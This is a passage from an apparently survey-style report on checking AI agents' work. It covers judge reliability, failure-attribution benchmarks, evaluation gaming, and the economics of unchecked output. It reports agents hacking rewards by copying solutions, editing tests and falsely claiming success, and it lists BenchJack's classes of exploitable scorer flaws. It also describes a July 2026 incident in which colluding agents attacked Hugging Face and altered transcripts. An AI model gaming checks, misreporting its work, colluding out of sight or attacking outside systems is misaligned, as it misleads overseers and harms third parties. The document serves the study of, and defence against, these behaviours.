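Asking a checker for two separate verdicts on each wrong output reveals whether its errors repeat. Let a be the share of wrong outputs that it accepts on one try, and q the share that it accepts on both. The correlation between the verdicts is

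(q − a²) / (a(1 − a)).

Suppose the checker accepts 30% of wrong outputs on a single try and 15.3% on both of two tries. If the verdicts were independent, only 9% would pass twice. The correlation between the verdicts is (0.153 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.3, the value in Han's main example of correlated gates. In a sample of 300 wrong outputs, about 46 would pass both tries, noticeably more than the 27 expected under independence.

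Two verdicts on each output aren't enough to identify what causes the correlation. The same figures would arise if the checker accepted the same 11.4% of wrong outputs every time and accepted each of the others 21% of the time. Ten checks would then let through at least 11.4% of wrong outputs, compared with 1.8% in Han's example. Telling these cases apart takes many more verdicts on each output.

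The repeated verdicts should also come from the settings that the live system uses. Kadaboina's pilot included a panel of three calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. The three calls always gave the same verdict, so the panel provided no more information than a single call.

### What to measure the checker against

The adjudicator can also make mistakes. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct and an adjudicator mislabels 2% of the correct outputs and 2% of the wrong ones. It labels 18 correct outputs as wrong and two wrong ones as correct, which leaves 116 outputs labelled wrong. A perfect checker would accept the 18 correct ones, so its measured false-accept rate would be 15.5% when its true rate is zero. The adjudicator has to be more reliable when wrong outputs are rarer.

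Errors in the reference probably affected Kadaboina's pilot. The three-model panel also judged the original, unmodified solutions, and it rejected 5% of those from HumanEval but 42% of those from MBPP, another set of short programming problems. Some of the MBPP solutions had real defects that their tests missed, so some of the apparent false rejections were correct. It is unclear how many, because only one person reviewed the disputed cases and Kadaboina had chosen the prompt using some of the same problems.

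Kadaboina describes measuring a model judge as a regress. It requires ground truth, and tests provide only part of that. Filling the gap means either writing better tests, which is the work the judge was meant to replace, or using a stronger judge, whose accuracy must also be measured. He sees three partial solutions, which are to bring in ground truth from outside, calibrate the judge against labelled data, or judge without a model. The first two still require the labels that the judge was supposed to make unnecessary.

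Pramāṇa, his proposed format for recording agents' claims, takes the last route where it can. An agent attaches to each claim a record of its source and type. If the claim is a measurement or a citation, a program fetches the source again and compares the value or the quoted passage. Claims based on inference or analogy may still need a language model to check them, and its answer can change from one run to the next. The format avoids the regress by checking something narrower than whether a diagnosis or a loan decision was right, and the pilot did not test how well it works.

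The regress matters less in practice when evidence from outside the models eventually shows whether an output was right. For example, a database shows whether a booking was made, and later events show whether a forecast was correct. Such evidence may be too slow or expensive to collect for every output, but developers only need it for a sample.

### Judges that cannot both be right

Even without an answer key, if one judge passes an output and another rejects it, one of them is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this in a test that compares how judges graded the same items. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks, for every possible number of correct items, whether all the judges could have met that minimum.

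Suppose two judges grade the same 100 outputs, and the user wants each judge to be right on at least 90% of the correct outputs and 90% of the wrong ones. If one judge accepts 80 outputs, it can meet this standard only if between 78 and 88 of the 100 are correct. If the other accepts 50, it can meet the standard only if between 45 and 55 are correct. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one judge falls short.

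This alarm never fires falsely, provided that each item has a right answer. But it doesn't show which judge is wrong, and it misses cases where judges agree on the same wrong answer. The second problem is serious because models' errors overlap so much. Comparing verdicts item by item catches disagreements that totals can hide, since two judges could each accept 50 outputs without accepting any of the same ones. In the proof search, the Gemini and GPT judges disagreed about three attempts, so at least one of them was wrong at least twice.

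Corrada-Emmanuel's demonstration seems to be mistaken. It compares GPT-4's verdicts on 25 pairs of answers with a human panel's, and concludes that the two graders can't both be right more than half the time on each kind of verdict. But if the panel's verdicts were all correct, GPT-4 would be right on 75%, 56% and 100% of the three kinds. Both graders would then be above half, so the alarm should not fire. The principle still holds, because it depends only on counting.

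### Finding the agent and the step

Failure attribution means identifying which agent and which step caused a run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for automating this. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and step in each run. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those through discussion.

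One study tested three ways for a model to find the agent and step that caused a failure. The model read the whole record at once, read it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the record that contained the mistake. The best results were 53.5% accuracy on the agent and 14.2% on the step. On Magentic-One, a hand-designed system with much longer records, no method found the right step more than 8.77% of the time.

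Part of the difficulty was missing information, because Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this makes at least 21% of Who&When's runs impossible to diagnose reliably. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has complete records of 220 failed runs and includes what is needed to rerun each system.

An agent that could search these records and knew the correct answer to each task identified the agent responsible for the failure in 65.9% of runs and the step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy fell to 54% for the agent and 17% for the step. Letting it change a suspected step and rerun the system from there raised accuracy on the step to 33.3%. Better records helped much more than reruns, but the agent still misidentified the step in about two-thirds of runs.

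Developers can also build some of this information into the run. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes having agents generate text that can be traced back to them, which reduces the need to infer authorship from logs. That would help identify which agent introduced a claim, but not whether the claim caused the failure.

The TraceElephant benchmark sometimes attributes a failure to the checker. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 5, and a checker meant to catch such errors passes it at step 7. The benchmark attributes the failure to step 7, because the system could still have recovered until then. This attribution is useful for repairs, since a better checker might catch the same mistake from any agent. But if the checker had little chance of detecting the invented fact, it may be better to fix the agent that invented it.

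### Several errors in one run

Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failed run into a success, assuming that every later step is then right. If there are several, they choose the earliest. Suppose a run has unrelated mistakes at steps 3 and 9, and either would spoil the result. The mistake at step 3 is decisive, because once it is corrected, step 9 is assumed to be right too and the run succeeds.

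The answer can change if the system runs again after the correction. *ReCast* (2026), a newer attribution method, uses this version of the definition. If the system repeats the mistake at step 9 after step 3 is corrected, the run still fails. Correcting only step 9 doesn't prevent the failure either, so neither mistake is decisive. *ReCast* still assigns each failed run a single root cause, although it notes that the other steps may contain errors.

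Experts also disagree about which steps are to blame. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts examine every step of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, all three blamed 16.2% and only one blamed 56.1%. One expert may think that an agent should have searched the web before writing code, while another may accept either order. Some experts may also have been more thorough than others.

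The researchers argue that benchmarks with one right answer make models look worse than they are. They ran each model three times and ranked the steps by how often the model marked them as faulty. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the experts' ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One's long runs, where random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on shorter runs, where random ranking scored 0.31. Models therefore find many of the steps that experts consider faulty, but this doesn't prove that the benchmark was the main cause of the earlier results, because the new measure counts partial matches and a score of 0.44 still leaves a lot of disagreement.

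An error found in a failed run may not have caused the failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined debates in which agents discussed a question over several rounds. Of 500 debates that reached the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but agents persisted with a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones. Part of that gap is expected, because a group that ends up wrong has failed to correct itself. Even so, a developer who suspects that a particular error causes failures can learn a lot by checking how often it occurs in successful runs.

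### EDGE and DCFA

Two methods from September 2026 use the links between errors. One of them, *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026), tries to list all the errors in a run. It starts from runs in which annotators have marked the errors, and connects one type of error to another if the first usually comes earlier and makes the second more likely.

The researchers test some of these links by having a model remove the earlier error from a recorded run and continue from there, with all tool outputs held fixed. Another model then judges whether the later error still occurs. For example, correcting formatting errors reduced later failures to keep track of context. To diagnose a new run, a model lists the errors it finds, and EDGE then prompts it to look for error types that tend to follow those.

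The table shows results on TRAIL, a benchmark in which annotators marked every error in each run. The F1 score covers only the type of error. It combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model reported, and 100 is perfect. The last two columns give the percentage of errors for which the model identified both the type and the place.

| Model and source of the runs | F1 without EDGE | F1 with EDGE | Type and place without EDGE | Type and place with EDGE |
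|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA (general questions) | 33.5 | 42.1 | 13.7 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SWE-Bench (software bugs) | 26.7 | 39.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | 37.1 | 30.3 | 12.7 | 7.4 |

EDGE improved the F1 score for seven of the eight models or model families in the main comparison on GAIA, and for all eight on SWE-Bench. It helps a model recognise what went wrong much more than where it went wrong, which limits its value for repairs. The researchers built the graph partly from the runs they used for testing. When they rebuilt it without 25 of the runs and tested it on those 25, two models still gained 8.4 and 2.4 points, but the smaller gain could be chance with so few runs.

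On runs labelled using Cemri and colleagues' catalogue of failures, EDGE raised the F1 score for most models but lowered accuracy for seven of eight. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of diagnosis because most types of failure are absent from any one run. A program that always answered "no" would be 69.5% accurate, more than any of these models with or without EDGE. Accuracy alone would also be a poor measure of a checker if the generator it checks rarely makes mistakes.

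*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for one decisive error in a run. A model lists the suspicious steps, links those that seem to depend on one another, and proposes one as that error. Another model follows the links backwards and forwards from that step and estimates, without rerunning the system, how much closer each correction would bring the result to the correct answer.

On Who&When's shorter runs, which average about nine steps, DCFA found the labelled step 44.8% of the time, averaged across six models, compared with 32.3% for the best earlier method. On Magentic-One's runs, which average about 52 steps, it scored 20.7%, compared with 16.7%. That set contains only 58 runs, so the gain is about two runs per model. DCFA took about 300 seconds per run, compared with 31 for the best earlier method. It also needs the correct answer to the task, so developers can use it only on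 work whose answer they already know, such as test tasks.

One of the 58 runs shows how much the choice of definition matters. The task was to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure language. The right answer was a backtick, but the system answered "k". At step 8, the web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. At step 9, the orchestrator passed them on without checking. At step 12, another agent made up a solution from them.

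Wang and colleagues blame step 12 because they estimate that correcting it helps the most, while correcting step 8 or step 9 only reduces the damage. Step 8 is the earliest mistake, and under a rule that traces failures to missed checks, step 9 could be the source if the orchestrator was responsible for checking. A developer could reasonably start with any of the three, and would have to rerun the system to learn which repair works.

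## How do agents game the tests that judge them?

Evaluation gaming, also called reward hacking, means getting a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. An agent may find work that the checker wrongly accepts and hand in more of it. A checker's measured false-accept rate therefore holds only while the agent keeps making the same kinds of mistake.

An agent can game a test without breaking any stated rule, so NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating by the evaluator's intent. If a test is meant to show whether an agent can repair a program and the agent copies someone else's published repair, the score is poor evidence of its skill, even if the instructions didn't forbid copying or the model didn't understand that it shouldn't. Gaming also distorts comparisons, because a model that does the intended work can score lower than one that takes the shortcut.

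### Where undeserved scores come from

Undeserved scores can come from flaws in the scorer, from training that rewards high scores, and from selection among many attempts. These often occur together, but they need different remedies.

A flawed scorer can pass bad work even when nobody tried to fool it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer that gave full marks to an empty submission. The paper counts a score as misleading only if the records show that the test made a shortcut available and that the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a file it shouldn't have seen, but doesn't use it, has not inflated its score.

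Training can turn an occasional shortcut into a habit, because reinforcement learning makes behavior that earns high scores more frequent. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how Poolside, a company that builds coding models, discovered this. Over one weekend, a model in training improved by 20% on SWE-bench Pro, to about 64%. That would have topped the public ranking, above much larger models, but its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. The agent had been finding reference solutions that were accessible in the test environment.

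Keeping only the attempts that a scorer accepts can produce mostly wrong results, even without training or any tendency to cheat. Suppose a system makes 100,000 attempts at a hard task. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct and one in 100 is wrong but accepted anyway, the system keeps 100 correct solutions and 1,000 wrong ones, so 91% of what it keeps is wrong.

This scorer rejects 99% of wrong work, but it still accepts about ten wrong attempts for every correct one because correct work is so rare. Making more attempts doesn't change that ratio. A system that stops at the first accepted attempt needs about 91 tries on average, and its result is wrong 91% of the time. For 90% of accepted attempts to be correct, the scorer could accept no more than about one in 9,000 wrong attempts. Numerical scores have the same problem, because a search like AlphaEvolve's tends to keep candidates that benefit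 from a loose tolerance.

Training on the accepted attempts makes the problem worse. In the example, 91% of the training data would be attempts that passed without solving the task. If the generator learned to reproduce the accepted attempts exactly, its score would rise from 1.1% to 100%, but it would solve the task only 9% of the time.

### What a deliberate audit can exploit

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system built to find out how many benchmarks can be gamed. BenchJack directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent first works out how the benchmark runs and where the scorer handles material that a tested model could influence. It then looks for known kinds of flaw, writes an attack and runs it to confirm that it works. The attack must run the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions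 available to a model being tested.

Wang and colleagues derived eight classes of flaw from past incidents:

- The agent and the scorer share an environment.
- The agent can reach the answers.
- The scorer runs code or data that the agent controls.
- Text in the agent's output can sway a model judge.
- The scorer matches text too loosely.
- The scoring rules leave out part of what the task requires.
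- The scorer trusts reports that the agent can influence.
- The agent has more permissions than it needs.

BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks and earned near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The high scores came mainly from flaws that affected every task, most often a shared environment or a scorer that relied on the wrong reports.

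Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped almost all of the original attacks. But when BenchJack attacked again, the share of tasks it could game had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Several other benchmarks had basic design faults that small repairs can't correct, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process.

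Zero here means BenchJack found no further attack. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, so they may share blind spots, and a different attacker might still succeed. The figures near 100% come from an agent that studied the scorer and was told to beat it. They measure how much gaming is possible on a benchmark, which can be far more than models do when they are just trying to complete a task.

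### What models do without being told to cheat

Some researchers measure unprompted gaming by building tasks that let them detect whether an agent took a shortcut. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models data-processing and programming tasks in a workspace that contained shortcuts, as Thaman argues many public benchmarks do. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed existing coding tasks so that their tests contradicted the written request. *BAITBENCH* (2026) consists of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts.

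Other researchers examine recorded runs on existing benchmarks. Shao and colleagues used HackDetect, a tool in which a model judge must point to evidence in the run's records. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 runs that had passed.

| Study | What the researchers examined | Share gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman | 13 models, with honest solutions available | 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model |
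| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, with a strict prompt, on tasks that no honest solution can pass | 1% to 76% of tasks, depending on the task set |
| *BAITBENCH* | Seven agents on tasks with planted shortcuts | 57.1% of runs |
| Shao and colleagues | 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks | 0% to 67.0%, depending on the benchmark |
| Luo and colleagues | Tasks passed on SWE-bench Pro | 0% to 73%, depending on the model |

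The range is wide partly because the designs differ. One task in ImpossibleBench is to write a function that counts the whole numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have equal numbers of even and odd digits. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, the correct count is two (12 and 18), but the altered test expects three. The agent is told to follow the written request and to stop and report any contradiction, so an agent that passes has broken its instructions.

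GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks when one expected value was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter problems from LiveCodeBench, the rates were 2.9% and 1%, respectively. An honest agent would fail all of these tasks, so the rates don't estimate how often GPT-5 games ordinary ones. But the situation is realistic, because OpenAI's audits of the SWE-bench family found that benchmarks contain impossible tasks by accident.

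Thaman's tasks all had honest solutions, and the rates were much lower. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts, where successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model gamed the harder versions more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0% to 1.2%. The pattern across all 13 models is statistically significant, though neither of these two increases is significant alone. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent that behaves well on easy tasks will do so on hard ones.

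Longer chains of tasks also led to more gaming. The rate rose sharply at five steps and then levelled off. The fifth step was the first that the grader checked against information the agent couldn't see. Before that, agents could confirm their own results. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive when an agent can't tell whether its honest work is good enough.

Thaman's strongest evidence about training comes from two models that DeepSeek built from the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, gamed 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, gamed 13.9%. All of their training after the base model differed, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. Among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, those that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also game more, but these models differ in many other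 ways.

The low rates are less precise than they look. Thaman's confidence intervals imply about 275 observations per model, or about 70 for each of the four task families. The smallest possible rate above zero for a family would then be about 1.4%, but he lists rates as low as 0.3%. This imprecision is too small to explain the gap between 0.6% and 13.9%.

HackDetect's results depend heavily on the benchmark. It found evidence of gaming in 431 runs, and 355 of these came from two benchmarks, Frontier Science (67.0% of 494 runs) and AutoLab (66.7% of 36). It found such evidence in only 4.1% of the other 1,855 runs, even though Shao and colleagues had chosen 478 of those runs because they already looked suspicious.

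Frontier Science is a benchmark of research questions that models are meant to work out themselves, but agents mostly found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. GPT-5.5 did this or took another shortcut in 65.0% of its passing runs, and Kimi K2.6 in 69.7%, so the benchmark seems to matter more here than the choice between these models. When agents attempted the same tasks without the source paper, the average score fell by 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1. These rates of shortcut-taking are probably too low, because HackDetect, the tool used to detect the shortcuts, missed more copied solutions than it wrongly flagged honest ones. In a sample of 53 runs labelled by hand, it caught only 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of 12 honest ones.

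Shao and colleagues also measured inflation in four other cases, and all five gaps lie between 0.45 and 1.00. These are individual cases where a fair comparison happened to exist, and the researchers built one of them themselves as a probe. They show how large the inflation can be, but not its usual size.

Models can game the same benchmark at very different rates. Luo and colleagues compared Anthropic models on SWE-bench Pro tasks that all of the compared models had passed. Claude Opus 4.7 gamed 24% of them and Claude Fable 5 gamed 73%, but the newer Claude Fable 5.1 gamed 11%. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. BenchJack could game nearly every task on this benchmark, so all of these models had the opportunity.

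Luo and colleagues warn against concluding that newer models cheat less. The models ran under different conditions, including different access to the network and to old versions of the code, which may explain some of the drop in gaming. A model that stops gaming a task may also fail it, which removes the task from the comparison. That effect is small for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had still gamed 67% of the 36 tasks that both models passed.

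Luo and colleagues distinguish gaming from passes that are merely unearned. In one run, an agent retrieved only the opening words of an article, wrote that the article listed a certain artwork, claimed to have verified everything, and passed. They classified the pass as unearned because nothing showed that the agent was exploiting a weakness in the grading. To count a pass as gaming, they require evidence of a specific shortcut, a deliberate choice to use it, and an effect on the grade. A count based on the evaluator's intent alone, like NIST's, would be higher.

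### How gaming changes a published number

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, and its estimate depends on how it treats the runs in which the model cheated.

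| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The way cheating is scored can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on three and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if those runs are left out, and 60% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so it is longer than these tasks under the last method and shorter under the other two.

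None of the ways to score a run in which the model cheated is clearly right. Counting the run as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving such runs out removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The problem is worse for tasks this long because only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

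METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had the right to approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

### When agents share what they learn

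Most evaluations assume that one run doesn't affect another. That assumption failed in July 2026 during a security evaluation at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and many worked together to try to understand the scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of the material, so some details may be wrong.

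The incident matters for anyone who counts repeated runs as separate evidence. By the formula Kohli used for panels of judges, 1,000 runs with a correlation of 0.01 between any two carry as much information as 91 independent runs. If the agents succeed half the time, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, but a developer who assumed the runs were independent would report 3.

Communication can also spread a loophole from one agent to the others. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw in the scorer. If the agents are isolated, about one finds it on average, which hardly affects the overall score. If they can share the discovery, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds it, in which case all 1,200 can use it. A test of a single agent would probably not reveal the flaw.

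Agreement between agents also becomes weaker evidence when they share answers. MAKER's voting worked on the Towers of Hanoi partly because separate calls rarely repeated an error. If one agent passes its answer to four others, five matching answers provide about as much evidence as one. Sharing can also be part of a system's design, as with the library of lemmas that the three proof-search runs shared.

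Reviewers may also be unable to judge an agent from its own record. In the July incident, some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks because the results would help the group. An agent's score then doesn't reflect what it contributed, and a reviewer who reads one transcript at a time may miss why the agent acted as it did.

Developers can test whether runs are isolated by giving one run a harmless phrase that appears nowhere else and searching the other runs for it. Finding nothing doesn't prove isolation, because the runs could still share other information. A safer approach is to run several batches on separate systems and treat each batch as a single observation. Ten batches of 100 runs then count as ten observations instead of 1,000, which makes it less likely that developers will overestimate how much independent evidence they have.

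### Defences

Separating the agent from the scorer is probably the most effective defence. Thaman protected the scoring files, restricted which other files agents could read, checked that agents had completed each step and randomised intermediate results. These changes cut gaming from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). The repaired benchmarks that BenchJack's attacks could no longer defeat also kept the agent well apart from the scorer. Separation is much easier to build in at the start than to add later.

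In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests from agents almost eliminated successful cheating, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored their performance and blocked some forms of cheating. It worked best for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a model judge detected clear cases of gaming well and that adding hidden tests improved detection very little.

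Clearer instructions greatly reduce cheating in some models. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. With the same strict prompt, o3 cheated 33% of the time. On the more complex SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted work that they had recognised as invalid.

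Letting agents flag a faulty task for a person and end the run was more effective for OpenAI's models. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, but also raised the pass rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%. The same trade-off applies to a multi-agent system that sends rejected work back for another try.

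### Why patching alone falls short

Developers can audit a benchmark before release and fix the flaws they find, as BenchJack does. But NIST points out that an agent able to write and run code can act on its environment in many ways the designers didn't intend. After Poolside removed the reference solutions from its test environments, Adams and colleagues found agents looking for them in public code repositories. When they blocked the main repository site, agents looked elsewhere on the web.

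Blocking all web access would stop this, but many tasks need the web, and developers want to measure how well agents use it. It is also unclear what counts as cheating. In one task, an agent found published code for a similar problem and drew on it without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues regard this as a normal part of software engineering, so they don't simply count it as cheating.

Repaired tasks need testing with new runs as well as old ones. A common test is to repeat the recorded shortcut and confirm that it fails. When Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks, one repair passed this test even though another copy of the protected material remained in the environment. One of seven fresh attempts read that copy. After they removed it, no fresh attempt reached the material and one solved the task honestly.

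Closing a loophole can make a benchmark much harder. Three models had passed a robotics task by retrieving a published description of the robot. After Luo and colleagues blocked outside access, each model tried three more times, and only one of the nine attempts, by Fable 5, passed. Scores from before and after such a fix aren't comparable.

### Reading transcripts and reporting gamed runs

Because repaired tests can still be gamed, developers also look at how agents earned their scores. Adams and colleagues use model judges to look for known forms of gaming, and have people and models review samples for new ones. They also want judges to consider the instructions, because penalising a shortcut is fairer if the prompt ruled it out.

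Zhong and colleagues found that model judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on short LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. In the example where 91% of accepted attempts were false, a monitor that caught 65% of the false ones and never flagged an honest one would still leave 78% of the remaining accepted attempts false. If it caught 89%, the share would be 52%. Even with a fairly good monitor, most accepted attempts can therefore be false when a weak scorer selects them.

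*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* found that judges detect gaming better when they can compare several transcripts. They performed poorly on single transcripts and could be swayed by an agent's false claims of success. Comparison works best when the group contains a good mix of honest and gamed runs, which a developer can't guarantee. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids the need for a judge by planting shortcuts whose use a program can detect. This method measures how often an agent takes the planted shortcuts, but it can't detect others.

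The transcripts may be incomplete or false. In Thaman's tests, 72% of gamed runs by models with visible reasoning contained an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was a sensible way to save time. A reviewer looking only for such statements would miss the other 28%. In the July incident, agents made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts investigators evaluated. Developers therefore need records that agents cannot change, such as logs kept outside the agents' environment.

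When gaming remains possible, the most useful thing to publish is how many runs were gamed and how the score treats them. METR's three estimates show that the result depends on how gamed runs are counted. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the share of unearned passes alongside the score. In its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), Poolside reports that all four of its agent benchmarks could be gamed. It repaired the test environments and had a judge and people review the runs. The review found no significant gaming, but the judge looked only for strategies that Poolside already knew about.

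## Who checks when agents produce more than people can review?

Suppose a developer takes six hours to write a change to a program and a colleague takes half an hour to review it. If agents write the change without using any of the developer's time, the review still takes half an hour, so a team that reviews everything can produce at most 13 times as much as before. If code that nobody on the team wrote takes an hour to review, the limit falls to 6.5 times. Programs can raise the limit for work they can check. For the rest, a team that wants more output has to review less of it, review it faster or leave the review to other models.

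### An economic model of unchecked work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model from two costs. The cost of automating a task is

i / K,

where i is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for harder tasks, and K measures the computing power and knowledge available to agents. The cost of checking the result is

w × t / S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is how long it takes before anyone can tell whether the work was right, and S is the expert's experience. Automation gets cheaper as computing power grows. Checking gets cheaper only if wages fall, experts gain experience or the truth emerges sooner.

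In the model, a firm uses an agent when automating a task costs less than the wage, and it can afford to check the work when checking costs less than a budget B.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are cheaper | "Safe industrial zone" | "Runaway risk zone" |
| People are cheaper | "Human artisan zone" | "Pure tacit zone" |

The share of tasks on which agents are cheaper equals w × K until it reaches 100%, so doubling K doubles it. Suppose people can afford to check half of all tasks, spread evenly from easy to hard. If agents are cheaper on 40% of tasks, 20% of all tasks fall in the runaway risk zone. Doubling K raises the share on which agents are cheaper to 80% and the share in the runaway risk zone to 40%.

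Catalini and colleagues measure the harm from unchecked work as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L,

where L is the amount of work that agents do, s is the share of it that people can affordably check, and τ describes how closely the work matches what people want, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 units of work, half of it checked and τ at 0.9, 50 units are both wrong and unchecked. Because they look like normal output at first, firms count them as production and build on them. Catalini and colleagues warn that this could lead to a "hollow economy", in which measured output soars but much of it is useless or harmful.

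Checking may also become more expensive over time, because experts gain experience by doing the routine work that agents take over. In the model, experience settles at a level proportional to the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice. If that time halves, experience eventually halves and each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19%. These findings are a reason to expect fewer experts later, but they don't show that a shortage already exists.

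These predictions depend on strong assumptions. The formula for X treats checked work as free of errors. If the checkers in the example had a false-accept rate of 20%, 60 units of wrong work would get through instead of 50. The cost of checking also includes the whole wait until the truth is known, because Catalini and colleagues regard the checker as liable until then. By that reasoning, checking a ten-year forecast costs about 520 times as much as checking a one-week forecast, even if reading each takes an hour. This is the main reason they conclude that most long-term work is too expensive to check.

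Catalini and colleagues' model seems to treat wages inconsistently. They hold wages fixed when they predict that checks become more expensive as experience declines. But to explain why top experts are too expensive for most checks, they assume that wages rise faster than experience. Under that second assumption, their formula makes checks cheaper as experience declines.

Catalini and colleagues also assume that using AI to check AI greatly increases hidden errors, because the generator and the checker share blind spots. Kohli's panel of judges showed that this overlap is real, but Catalini and colleagues don't estimate its size. They define checks that a program can carry out as ordinary automated work, so only checks that need people count towards the bottleneck. Their model therefore explains how unchecked work could build up, but the speed depends on quantities that researchers have to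 measure.

### Code review at one company

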